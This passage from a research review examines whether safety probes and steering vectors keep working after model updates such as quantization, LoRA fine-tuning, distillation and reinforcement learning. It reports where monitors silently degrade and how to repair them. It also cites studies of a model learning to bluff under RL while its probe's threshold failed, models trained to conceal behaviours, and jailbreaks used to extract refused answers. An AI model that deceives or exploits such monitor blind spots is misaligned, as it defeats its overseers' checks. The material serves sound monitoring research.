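In 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations. The new probes regained a median of 98% of the lost performance, so a linear probe could still read the monitored property from the updated models. The old probes had failed because they were reading the wrong direction. Duan's repair experiments, covered later, also support this.

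### Differences between monitors

The same updates affected the four properties very differently. These figures combine quantization and fine-tuning, with 630 cells per property:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Median change in recall at 5% false alarms | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
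| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of these cells are quantization cells, which had only 16 big drops in total, so the rates after fine-tuning are higher. Among the fine-tuning cells, there must have been a big drop in 82% to 86% of those for privacy, 50% to 54% for harmfulness, 31% for high-stakes and 8% to 12% for refusal-compliance.

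Part of this spread comes from the AUC scale, which is compressed near 1. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its class separation for its AUC to drop by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. Under the same assumptions, the median AUCs imply that the refusal-compliance probes kept about 92% of their separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes probes 88%, and the privacy probes 69%. Privacy is still an outlier, but the other three are much closer together than their rates of big drops suggest.

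Duan offers two explanations for the privacy result. Some of the fine-tuning directly trained the models to handle personal information differently. Personal information is also a narrow, surface-level property, which may lie along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Direct training can't be the whole explanation, because the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC under each of three updates examined more closely, and at least one of those updates trained safety rather than privacy. The harmfulness probes, by contrast, degraded mainly under safety training and lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter.

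All these probes use activations from the end of the prompt. Duan also tested probes on the model's response in 12 cells, and their AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for prompt probes. Probes that monitor responses may therefore degrade faster across model updates than probes that monitor prompts, although 12 cells are too few to establish this.

### Recall can fall while AUC barely moves

The high-stakes probes' median AUC fell by only 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. With Gaussian scores of equal spread, recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% is

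$$\text{recall} = \Phi(d' - 2.33),$$

because the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. An AUC of 0.983 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.99 and a recall of 75%. An AUC of 0.969 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.63 and a recall of 62%. The formula thus predicts a loss of about 13 points, close to the measured one. For harmfulness it predicts a loss of 10 points, which is also what Duan found. It does less well for privacy and refusal-compliance, where it predicts larger losses than the measured ones.

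If Duan reset the threshold on each updated model to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, as the name of the measure implies, these losses come from weaker separation, so recalibrating can't undo them. A deployed monitor that keeps its old threshold can also be affected by the kind of shift that Shire and Kim measured in Mistral-7B.

These recall figures are noisy, most of all for refusal-compliance. Its test set would have only about 60 unsafe prompts, so the median losses of 0.033 and 0.017 mean missing about two more prompts and one more prompt, respectively.

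In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic evaluate probes by the area under the curve (AUC) of recall plotted against the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They chose this measure because they consider ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-alarm rates and recall at one rate too noisy. It would suit a test of model updates well, provided the test set has thousands of harmless prompts.

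### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict each cell's change in AUC before measuring anything on the updated model. The inputs were the monitor, the update, the layer, the probe's performance on the original model, and measures of the original activations, such as the distance between the class centers. Duan compared several standard machine-learning methods with lookup tables that predict the average change for similar cells, such as those with the same update and layer.

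To test whether the predictions generalize, Duan left out one update, monitor, model or family of updates at a time and predicted its cells from the rest. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering:

| Left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
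| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved it in three. The test that leaves one model out is weak because, with only two models, the predictor learns from just one.

The two largest improvements may be somewhat inflated. Merged and runtime LoRA are separate families in this test, although they gave nearly identical results. When Duan left one out, the training data still included the other. A learned predictor can use this overlap through inputs such as the purpose of the fine-tuning, but a lookup table based on the name of the update cannot. Leaving out both forms of LoRA together would be a harder and more realistic test.

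Duan's predictor reached a rank correlation of 0.669 using only simple descriptions such as the monitor, update and layer, and 0.703 with everything else added. If a team could recheck only 30% of its cells, choosing those with the highest predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives Duan tried. Duan recommends the predictor only for deciding which probes to check first, since it can't show that a particular probe still works.

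### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos asked whether an auditor who has trained a probe on a base model can reuse it on that model's successors. The study covered four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own instruction-tuned version, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

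Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest in a way that makes keyword matching difficult. Each group of safe prompts has unsafe counterparts with the same alarming words, and Tsatsos always tested the probe on a group that it hadn't seen in training. There were eight such groups, and the results are averages over them. The rotation is the angle between the two models' directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The share kept is the frozen probe's class separation divided by that of a new probe trained on the successor:

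| Base model (probe's AUC) | Successor | Change in AUC | Rotation | Share kept | $\cos\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | −0.003 | 35° | 98% | 82% |
| | Instruction-tuned | −0.006 | 34° | 91% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | −0.011 | 35° | 88% | 82% |
| | Instruction-tuned | +0.017 | 24° | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | +0.003 | 31° | 92% | 86% |
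| | Instruction-tuned | +0.027 | 17° | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | +0.010 | 31° | 95% | 86% |
| | Instruction-tuned | +0.006 | 17° | 99% | 96% |

The frozen probes performed about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in performance. But they missed some of the difference between safe and unsafe prompts. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe's AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, while a new probe reached 0.951. The successors separated the two kinds of prompts better than their base models did, which partly hid the mismatch between the frozen probes and the successors.

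The earlier pattern, in which probes on distilled models keep more separation than $\cos\theta$ predicts, is uncertain. Tsatsos calls it exploratory, and the intervals extend 10 to 19 percentage points on either side of each difference. The changes in AUC are also uncertain. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval includes losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the true range is wider because the eight groups share most of their training prompts.

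To check whether a rotation of 30° to 35° is unusual, Tsatsos also constructed 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from splitting the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three compared prompts by length, by whether they began with "How" and by whether they contained a capitalized word after the first. Distillation rotated the control directions by similar amounts, and the length direction rotated more than the safety direction in all four families. The rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of distillation.

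### The OR-Bench check

A probe could transfer perfectly and still be a poor detector of harm. To check for this, Tsatsos tested the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful. Transfer again had little effect on AUC, with changes between −0.015 and +0.053. But the probes' AUC on the base models was only 0.67 to 0.84, which is 0.03 to 0.20 above the 0.64 scored by a text classifier that uses only short sequences of characters.

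On OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones at the default threshold. The ranking of the prompts barely changed, but their scores shifted relative to the threshold.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the update. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts on the model the probe came from. A team that recalibrates a probe after an update should therefore use prompts that resemble its own traffic.

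### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned | Base |
| Updates | Quantization, LoRA, QLoRA | Distillation, instruction tuning |
| Prompts | Four datasets, including XSTest | XSTest, with OR-Bench as a check |
| Test prompts | 30% of each dataset | A type of prompt not seen in training |
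| Layer | Six fixed layers | The best layer on the training prompts |
| Token position | Final token | Average of the last eight tokens |
| Format | Chat template | Raw text |

The choice of prompts explains much of the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos. In Duan's results, fine-tuning caused big drops in about half of the harmfulness cells but in at most 12% of the XSTest cells, with the same updates, layers and kind of probe. The median change on XSTest, which both studies used, was −0.005, well within the range that Tsatsos found.

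However, it isn't clear why XSTest is so stable. AUC changes little near 1, which hides some of the damage in Duan's benchmark, where these probes started at 0.993. This can't explain Tsatsos's results, because those probes started at about 0.9, and losing a fifth of the class separation from there would have counted as a big drop. Tsatsos's probes probably scored lower on the same prompts because each test used an unfamiliar type of prompt.

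The OR-Bench test is only weak evidence that Tsatsos's result isn't specific to XSTest, because the probes were still trained on XSTest and three of the four had AUCs on OR-Bench so low that Duan would have excluded them.

Layer choice probably matters little. Tsatsos repeated the XSTest test with one fixed layer per model family, and the changes ranged from −0.019 to +0.027. A simpler probe, based on the difference between class averages, lost at most 0.030 at any layer of any successor. In Duan's benchmark, LoRA damaged probes at most depths, so choosing a better layer wouldn't have avoided the problem.

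The kind of fine-tuning may explain why some probes degraded, but this is a conjecture, and the evidence is mixed. Duan's harmfulness probes degraded most after safety training, and DeepSeek's distillation mainly taught reasoning. However, safety training hardly affected Duan's XSTest probes, and instruction tuning, which commonly includes safety training, didn't degrade Tsatsos's probes. Neither study applied both kinds of training to one model and tested the same probe on each resulting version.

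The effects of token position and prompt format are also untested. The model starts its answer from the final token of a chat prompt, so fine-tuning on answers might change the activations there more than at the user's words. Averaging over eight tokens might also cancel some of the changes. These ideas would be easy to test by applying both methods of reading activations to Duan's adapters.

### When the model's answers change too

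A frozen probe can also seem to fail because the model's answers have changed. This complicates a test in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025), which studied questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. The paper tested whether a probe could recover the answer the model would give, regardless of whether that answer was true.

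Researchers gave base versions of Gemma 2 and Yi a neutral sentence, "This document describes [entity]", and trained linear probes to predict the number each model gave when asked directly. They then applied the probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with answers obtained through jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. For many attributes, especially those of countries, the base probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. The base probes often did much worse for political figures and invented names, although the chat-model probes were frequently poor there too.

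Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that probes trained on the base model "sometimes" transfer to the chat model. A poor result is hard to interpret, because the probes were trained to predict the base model's answers but scored against the chat model's. If instruction tuning changed the answers, even a probe that still predicted the base model's answers perfectly would score poorly. Shrivastava and Holtzman also measured success by Pearson correlation, which, like AUC, doesn't change when a constant is added to every prediction.

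Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, changed models' beliefs deliberately. They trained models on synthetic documents describing an alternate reality and measured how well a probe fitted to the original model still separated real entities from fictional or invented ones. They compared two methods. One trains the chat model directly on the documents. The other, grafting, trains an adapter on the base model and adds the resulting weight changes to the chat model. A second stage of training taught the models to conceal the behaviors they had learned from the documents. The AUCs below are averages over four such behaviors:

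| Model | Before training | Direct, after documents | Direct, after concealment | Grafted, after documents | Grafted, after concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On the directly trained Qwen model, the frozen probe's AUC fell by 0.19 after the first stage, then recovered about half of that loss after the second, so the loss doesn't simply grow with the amount of fine-tuning. The method of changing the weights also mattered, since grafting the same documents into Qwen lowered AUC by only half as much.

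But part of this fall may have occurred because the probe was working correctly. The labels record what is real, while the probe is supposed to detect what the model believes. After direct training, the Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. A probe that accurately tracked this belief would disagree with the labels more often. Llama's result is harder to explain, because its stated beliefs also became much less accurate while the probe's AUC barely moved. Training a new probe on each updated model would help to distinguish an outdated probe from a change in the model's beliefs.

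### Probes after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change a model so little that a frozen probe works almost as well as before. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models that other researchers had trained from the same base models using only reinforcement learning. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe would still work after a larger change.

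*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a much larger effect. It follows a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favors answers scoring above the average of a group of attempts. The model was rewarded for writing code, while the probe had to identify which task belonged to a given entity in a prompt that listed several entity-task pairs. The accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell to 0.792.

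A new probe would thus have avoided about half of the loss, whereas new probes in Duan's benchmark recovered nearly everything. The remaining loss suggests that the model's activations also lost some linearly readable information about the pairs. But the evidence is inconsistent, because in another analysis of the same training run, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear trend in the accuracy of refitted probes. They caution that the difference between frozen and refitted probes doesn't cleanly separate rotation from lost information.

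*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a study of when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, reports a case in which only the probe's threshold failed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved logic problems that asked whether a statement could be derived from given facts and rules. The model earned a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, but earned a reward for "underivable" only if it also gave a correct justification. Under some reward values, it learned to answer "derivable" almost every time.

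Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe that distinguished derivable from underivable problems. In the ten models that learned to bluff, the frozen probe still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores for underivable problems had moved toward those for derivable ones, and at the original threshold it labelled 55% to 98% of underivable problems as derivable. In the models that ended training honest, the probe was still 91% to 99.6% accurate at that threshold.

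This is worrying for a monitor because the threshold failed in exactly the models that had started to give false answers. The probe's direction still carried the information, and a new threshold would have restored most of its accuracy, but choosing one requires problems with known answers. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, so it isn't clear how often bluffing would shift a probe's scores this way.

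Bottman and Oblomkov mention two related results. Nabi (2026) found that GRPO rotated the direction of a refitted probe without lowering its accuracy. Shi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning made a model less able to say "I don't know", but a frozen probe from the base model could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Both results fit the idea that training often changes how a model uses or arranges information without removing it.

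### Probes in production

Google uses probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe developing these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on activations from the model they wanted to monitor, rather than reusing probes from another model. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They then set its threshold on validation data, counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

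Kramár and colleagues focus on changes in what users send, such as very long prompts, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks. These changes caused serious failures even though the model stayed the same. A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks hidden in long ones. The design they selected missed 3% and raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. A model update would add to these problems, so a check after an update should cover long prompts and conversations as well as short questions.

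Repeating this work for a new model would take a large developer relatively little effort, since most of the labelled prompts can be reused. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Some of their test prompts came from people who had been attacking the later Claude 3.5 models, so the same prompts can be used with several models. For each new model, the developer has to run the prompts through it, fit a new probe and set the threshold again.

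Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. They therefore developed probes that can be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones. Such designs would also make it cheaper to fit a new probe for each model release.

Frozen transfer probably matters more to people who lack the probe's training data. An outside auditor may receive a probe without its labelled prompts, and a company that fine-tunes an open model may keep using a probe that someone else published for the original. Duan recommends that these users recheck their probes after any fine-tuning, even with small adapters, and at least briefly after quantization.

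## Tests of steering vectors on other versions of a model

A steering vector affects a model's output through the layers after the hook point, which a probe doesn't use. A probe's success on an updated model is therefore weak evidence that steering will work on that model, so researchers have to test steering directly.

A steering vector transfers successfully if it changes the target model's behavior in the intended way, has about as large an effect as the target model's own vector, and does no more damage to fluency. Researchers also need to test a random or mismatched vector of the same length, because adding almost any large vector changes a model's output somewhat. Suppose a model shows a behavior in 10% of its answers without steering, 50% with its own vector and 40% with its base model's vector. The base model's vector seems to keep 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75% of the effect.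 But if a random vector raises the rate to 25%, the model's own vector adds only 25 points beyond that and the base model's vector adds 15, so only 60% of the direction-specific effect transfers.

A researcher can apply a steering vector from one version of a model directly to another version with the same architecture. If the models differ in size, the researcher first has to map the vector from one to the other, as in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025).

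### Early tests on base and chat models

Two studies from 2024 gave encouraging early results. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, computed vectors for instructions such as answering in JSON or using only lowercase letters. They compared activations at the last token of each prompt with and without the instruction, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to a direction $u$ of length 1. For these format instructions, they chose the strength separately for each activation $x$:

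$$c = \bar{z} - x \cdot u,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of $x \cdot u$ on prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 12 and the current activation gives 5, they add $7u$. They chose the layer by testing several on separate prompts, with a check on perplexity.

They then added vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the base versions. Both base models followed the format instructions more often, whether or not the prompt also contained the instruction. For the 2B model, the vectors from the instruction-tuned version worked better than the base model's own. A vector for conciseness also shortened the 9B base model's answers, with a larger effect at higher strengths.

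The base model's own vectors may be a weak baseline. A base model is worse at following instructions, so the difference between its activations with and without an instruction may contain little that is useful for steering.

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained their vectors instead of averaging activations. Each question had one answer that showed a behavior, such as seeking power, and one that showed the opposite. They adjusted the vector so that adding it at one layer made the first answer more likely relative to the second, and subtracting it did the reverse. GPT-4 rated answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating rose from 1.67 to 2.38 when they added the vector and fell to 1.20 when they subtracted it.

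The paper also tests its Llama-2-chat steering vectors on Vicuna 7B and on a Chinese chat model fine-tuned from Llama-2-chat with LoRA. The test questions for the Chinese model were translated, so vectors trained on English answers had to work on Chinese text. The paper reports strong transfer to both models. Vicuna was fine-tuned from Llama 2 rather than from Llama-2-chat, which suggests that a vector can work on a model that shares a base with the original, as well as on one fine-tuned from the original.

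However, Cao and colleagues did not compare the transferred vectors with vectors trained on the two target models, so we don't know how much of the possible effect the transferred vectors kept. They checked for side effects only on the models where they had trained the vectors. On Llama-2-chat, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%.

### How much of the gain transfers

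Later work makes the missing comparison for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added a vector, initially all zeros, at every layer and trained only these vectors with reinforcement learning, keeping the model's weights fixed. A program rewards correct answers, and, as in GRPO, training favors answers that score above the average for the same problem. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

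In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these vectors raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 42.9, while training all the weights raised it to 43.8.

Sinii and colleagues then moved the vectors between related models. They expressed the result as a normalized gain, where 0 is the recipient's score without vectors and 1 is its score with its own:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{S_{donor} - S_{none}}{S_{own} - S_{none}}.$$

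For example, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 12.0 without vectors, 36.4 with its own and 30.0 with those from the Math version, so the normalized gain is 18.0 / 24.4 = 0.74. These are the results for all pairs:

| Recipient | Score: no vectors → own vectors | Gain with base model's vectors | Gain with Instruct model's vectors | Gain with Math model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 0.5 → 22.7 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
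| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 13.4 → 23.8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 → 34.1 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.0 → 36.4 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 35.8 → 38.9 | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 → 42.8 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.9 → 9.2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 3.3 → 21.8 | 0.74 | 1.00 | – |

In 10 of the 14 transfers, the recipient model gained less than 40% as much from the transferred vectors as from its own. Transfer from base to Instruct models worked best, with gains of 0.55 to 0.94, compared with 0.28 to 0.38 in the other direction. This helps people who fit vectors on a base model and want to use them on its chat version.

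The normalized figures can exaggerate small effects. The −0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct is a loss of about one point, divided by the three-point gap between using no vectors and using the model's own. By contrast, the base vectors' gain of 0.32 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an improvement of nine points.

The effect of the base model's vectors on the Instruct model also depended on the prompt format. For the Llama results in the table, Sinii and colleagues gave both models the same plain-text template. In a second test, they kept the same weights and base vectors but gave the Instruct model a template with special chat tokens. It then scored 11.8 without vectors, 26.1 with its own and 11.7 with the base model's, so the gain from the base vectors fell from 0.74 to about zero.

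One reason may be that the vectors partly change how a model begins and lays out its answers. In a separate experiment, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It mainly made the model more likely to start its answers with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A change like this might help a chat model given an unfamiliar template but not one given a more suitable template.

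Sinii and colleagues don't report a transfer test with random vectors. The failure with the second template makes it less likely that an arbitrary vector of this size would improve the scores, but a random vector would test this directly. They also don't report adjusting the strength for each recipient, which might have recovered some of the missing gain.

These results are consistent with those of Stolfo and colleagues, because the two studies used different kinds of vector as the target model's own. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared trained vectors with vectors extracted from activations on nine behaviors in 18 models. The best of six extracted variants came close to the trained vectors only for writing bullet points (0.88 against 0.89). For answering in French, talking like a pirate and playing a grumpy critic, the extracted vectors did no better than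 the unsteered model, which scores 0, while the trained ones scored 0.19 to 0.43. A transferred vector can therefore beat the target's extracted vector and still have much less effect than one trained on the target.

### Truthfulness vectors

Extracted vectors can transfer almost perfectly if the task is simple and post-training has not changed the direction. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took the difference between the average activations of Llama-3.1-8B on true and false statements, then used it to flip the model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". They defined $D$ as the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and measured the vector's effect as the change in $D$ divided by the largest possible change. If $D$ averages −0.6 on false statements and the vector raises it to 0.68, the change is 1.28 out of a possible 1.6, so the effect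 is 0.80.

Du and colleagues tried the base model's vector on the Instruct version and on a version that had only supervised fine-tuning, using six sets of statements. The post-trained models' own vectors had effects of 0.62 to 0.91, and the effect of the base model's vector was always within 0.04 of theirs. The base model's vector did slightly better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but this could be because it was longer, since they added each vector at its natural length.

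The test was easier than the mathematics one. The model had to give a one-word answer after four worked examples, so the test could not reveal damage to longer text. The directions were also very similar in the three versions. Du and colleagues found that post-training changed the refusal direction much more, and that the base model's refusal vector had only a limited effect on the post-trained models. Transfer therefore seems to depend on whether later training targeted the behavior the vector controls.

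Du and colleagues also cite *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which found similar vectors in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 for multiple-choice questions.

### A direction that only works after reasoning training

A vector can work in a target model but fail in the model it came from. Reasoning models often abandon a line of thought and try another, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied where this behavior comes from in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

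They collected 300 of the reasoning model's solutions and had GPT-4o mark the sentences where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through both models. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking event and subtracted an overall average. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42°.

Both vectors increased backtracking in the reasoning model by similar amounts. Neither made the base model backtrack at any strength tested, even though the base model already had the direction. Someone who tested either vector only on the base model would wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with backtracking.

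This experiment has better controls than the other transfer tests. Ward and colleagues varied the steering strength and tested vectors from all 32 layers. Vectors from both models worked best around layer 10. They also steered the reasoning model with random noise, with the average activation, with amplified copies of its own activations, and with vectors for other parts of a solution, such as deduction. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of these. Noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, so without this control the vector's effect would have looked larger than it was.

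Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", which becomes less reliable under steering. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged this way as backtracking when there was no steering, but only 48% at a steering strength of 12. If GPT-4o's labels are right, the word count overstates the increase in backtracking by roughly 30%. But those labels may be too strict, since Ward and colleagues judged about 83% of the flagged sentences to be real backtracking. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix shows that it doesn't directly promote words such as "wait", so it probably does more than insert them.

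The result comes from a single pair of models, and a base model may still respond to a vector for behavior learned in fine-tuning. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran the same prompts through a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned version, then added the difference between their activations to the base model as a steering vector. As the title indicates, this could make the base model misaligned more broadly.

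### Reusing a vector among reasoning models

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a vector to make a model reflect less. They took it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and applied it to two other reasoning models of the same size and architecture, with the same layer and strength. These are the results on MATH-500:

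| Model | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 78.4% | 1,547 → 1,008 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 81.6% | 1,660 → 1,147 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 81.2% | 1,323 → 1,016 |

As intended, the vector reduced words associated with reflection by about half or more in both recipients. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because the researchers cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, and a model that reflects less finishes more of its answers within that limit. The limit clearly affects accuracy, since the unsteered source model solved only 18.2% of the problems when limited to 1,024 tokens. With a much higher limit, the vector might help less or even remove useful checking.

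Zhuang and colleagues didn't extract vectors from the two recipient models, so DeepScaleR's smaller gain could mean that the vector suits it less well or that it had less room to improve. On the source model, they showed that the vector's direction matters. Reversing its sign lowered accuracy, and a vector made from an instruction to reflect less raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. They don't report these controls for the recipients.

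### Side effects differ between versions

A steering strength that is safe in one version of a model can ruin another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models for safety in three ways: training them to imitate good answers, to imitate answers that include reasoning, or to prefer good answers over bad ones. The first two methods used the same 20,000 prompts, mostly ordinary instructions, while preference training used about 11,000 prompts from a safety dataset alone. The direction associated with refusal differed from the base model's and between the three methods, and training on reasoning changed it most distinctively. The different data may partly explain the differences between preference training and the other two methods.

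They then steered each version with its own vector and tested it on 200 MMLU questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell as follows:

| Strength | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |

At a steering strength of 5, the version trained on reasoning kept 78% of its accuracy, while the other two kept less than half. But in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy changed by only a few points, even at higher strengths. Nguyen and colleagues didn't move vectors between versions, but their results show why a transfer test should measure side effects on the target model itself.

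Later training can also make a model more or less responsive to steering. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which steers models toward honesty, measured this at successive stages of training for OLMo-3-7B. In the branch that became a chat model, the steering score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after preference training and 0.3 at the end. In the reasoning branch, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4 after the final stage of reinforcement learning. If a vector has little effect after an update, it may be out of date, or the updated model may be harder to steer with any vector. Fitting a new vector to the updated model would distinguish the two.

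Most of these transfer tests measure the intended behavior much more carefully than fluency. Sadeghi and Becker's method for comparing directions within one model would help. A researcher could adjust the old vector, a new one and a random one until all three had the same side effect on predictions for unrelated text, then compare how much each changed the behavior.

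## Experiments in repairing and mapping artifacts

After a model update, the owner of a probe, dictionary or steering vector can fit a new one or try to repair the old one. The least demanding repairs need only a batch of prompts. Others also need the old model, and the most demanding involve training on millions of tokens.

### Adjusting the threshold or the scale

The simplest repairs keep the probe's direction. Shire and Kim test several, none of which needs new labels. In one, they run 1,000 stored prompts known to be harmless through the updated model and move the threshold until only ten score above it. Another, which they call quantile transfer, uses ordinary unlabelled traffic. If 18 of 1,000 such prompts exceeded the threshold before the update, the new threshold is the score that 18 of them exceed afterwards. This keeps the number of alarms constant but doesn't guarantee that the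 same prompts cause them.

Restandardisation corrects the probe's inputs. Many probes first scale each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and restandardisation means recomputing the original means and standard deviations on the updated model. Suppose an update moves a coordinate's mean from 2 to 5 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2. An activation one standard deviation above the mean was 3 and is now 7. The old scaling turns it into (7 − 2)/1 = 5, while the new scaling gives (7 − 5)/2 = 1, as before. This method can't undo a rotation, which mixes the coordinates.

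### Realigning the activations

To correct a rotation, Duan fitted a realignment map, a matrix $A$ that converts the updated model's activations back into the old model's coordinates. The map was fitted on pairs of activations, one from each model on the same unlabelled text. The frozen probe $h$ then takes $Ax$ as input instead of the updated model's activation $x$. For a linear probe, this is the same as replacing the weights $w$ with $A^\top w$, so the repaired probe runs as fast as the old one. The map depends on the model, the update and the layer but not on the monitored property, so one map repairs every probe at that layer.

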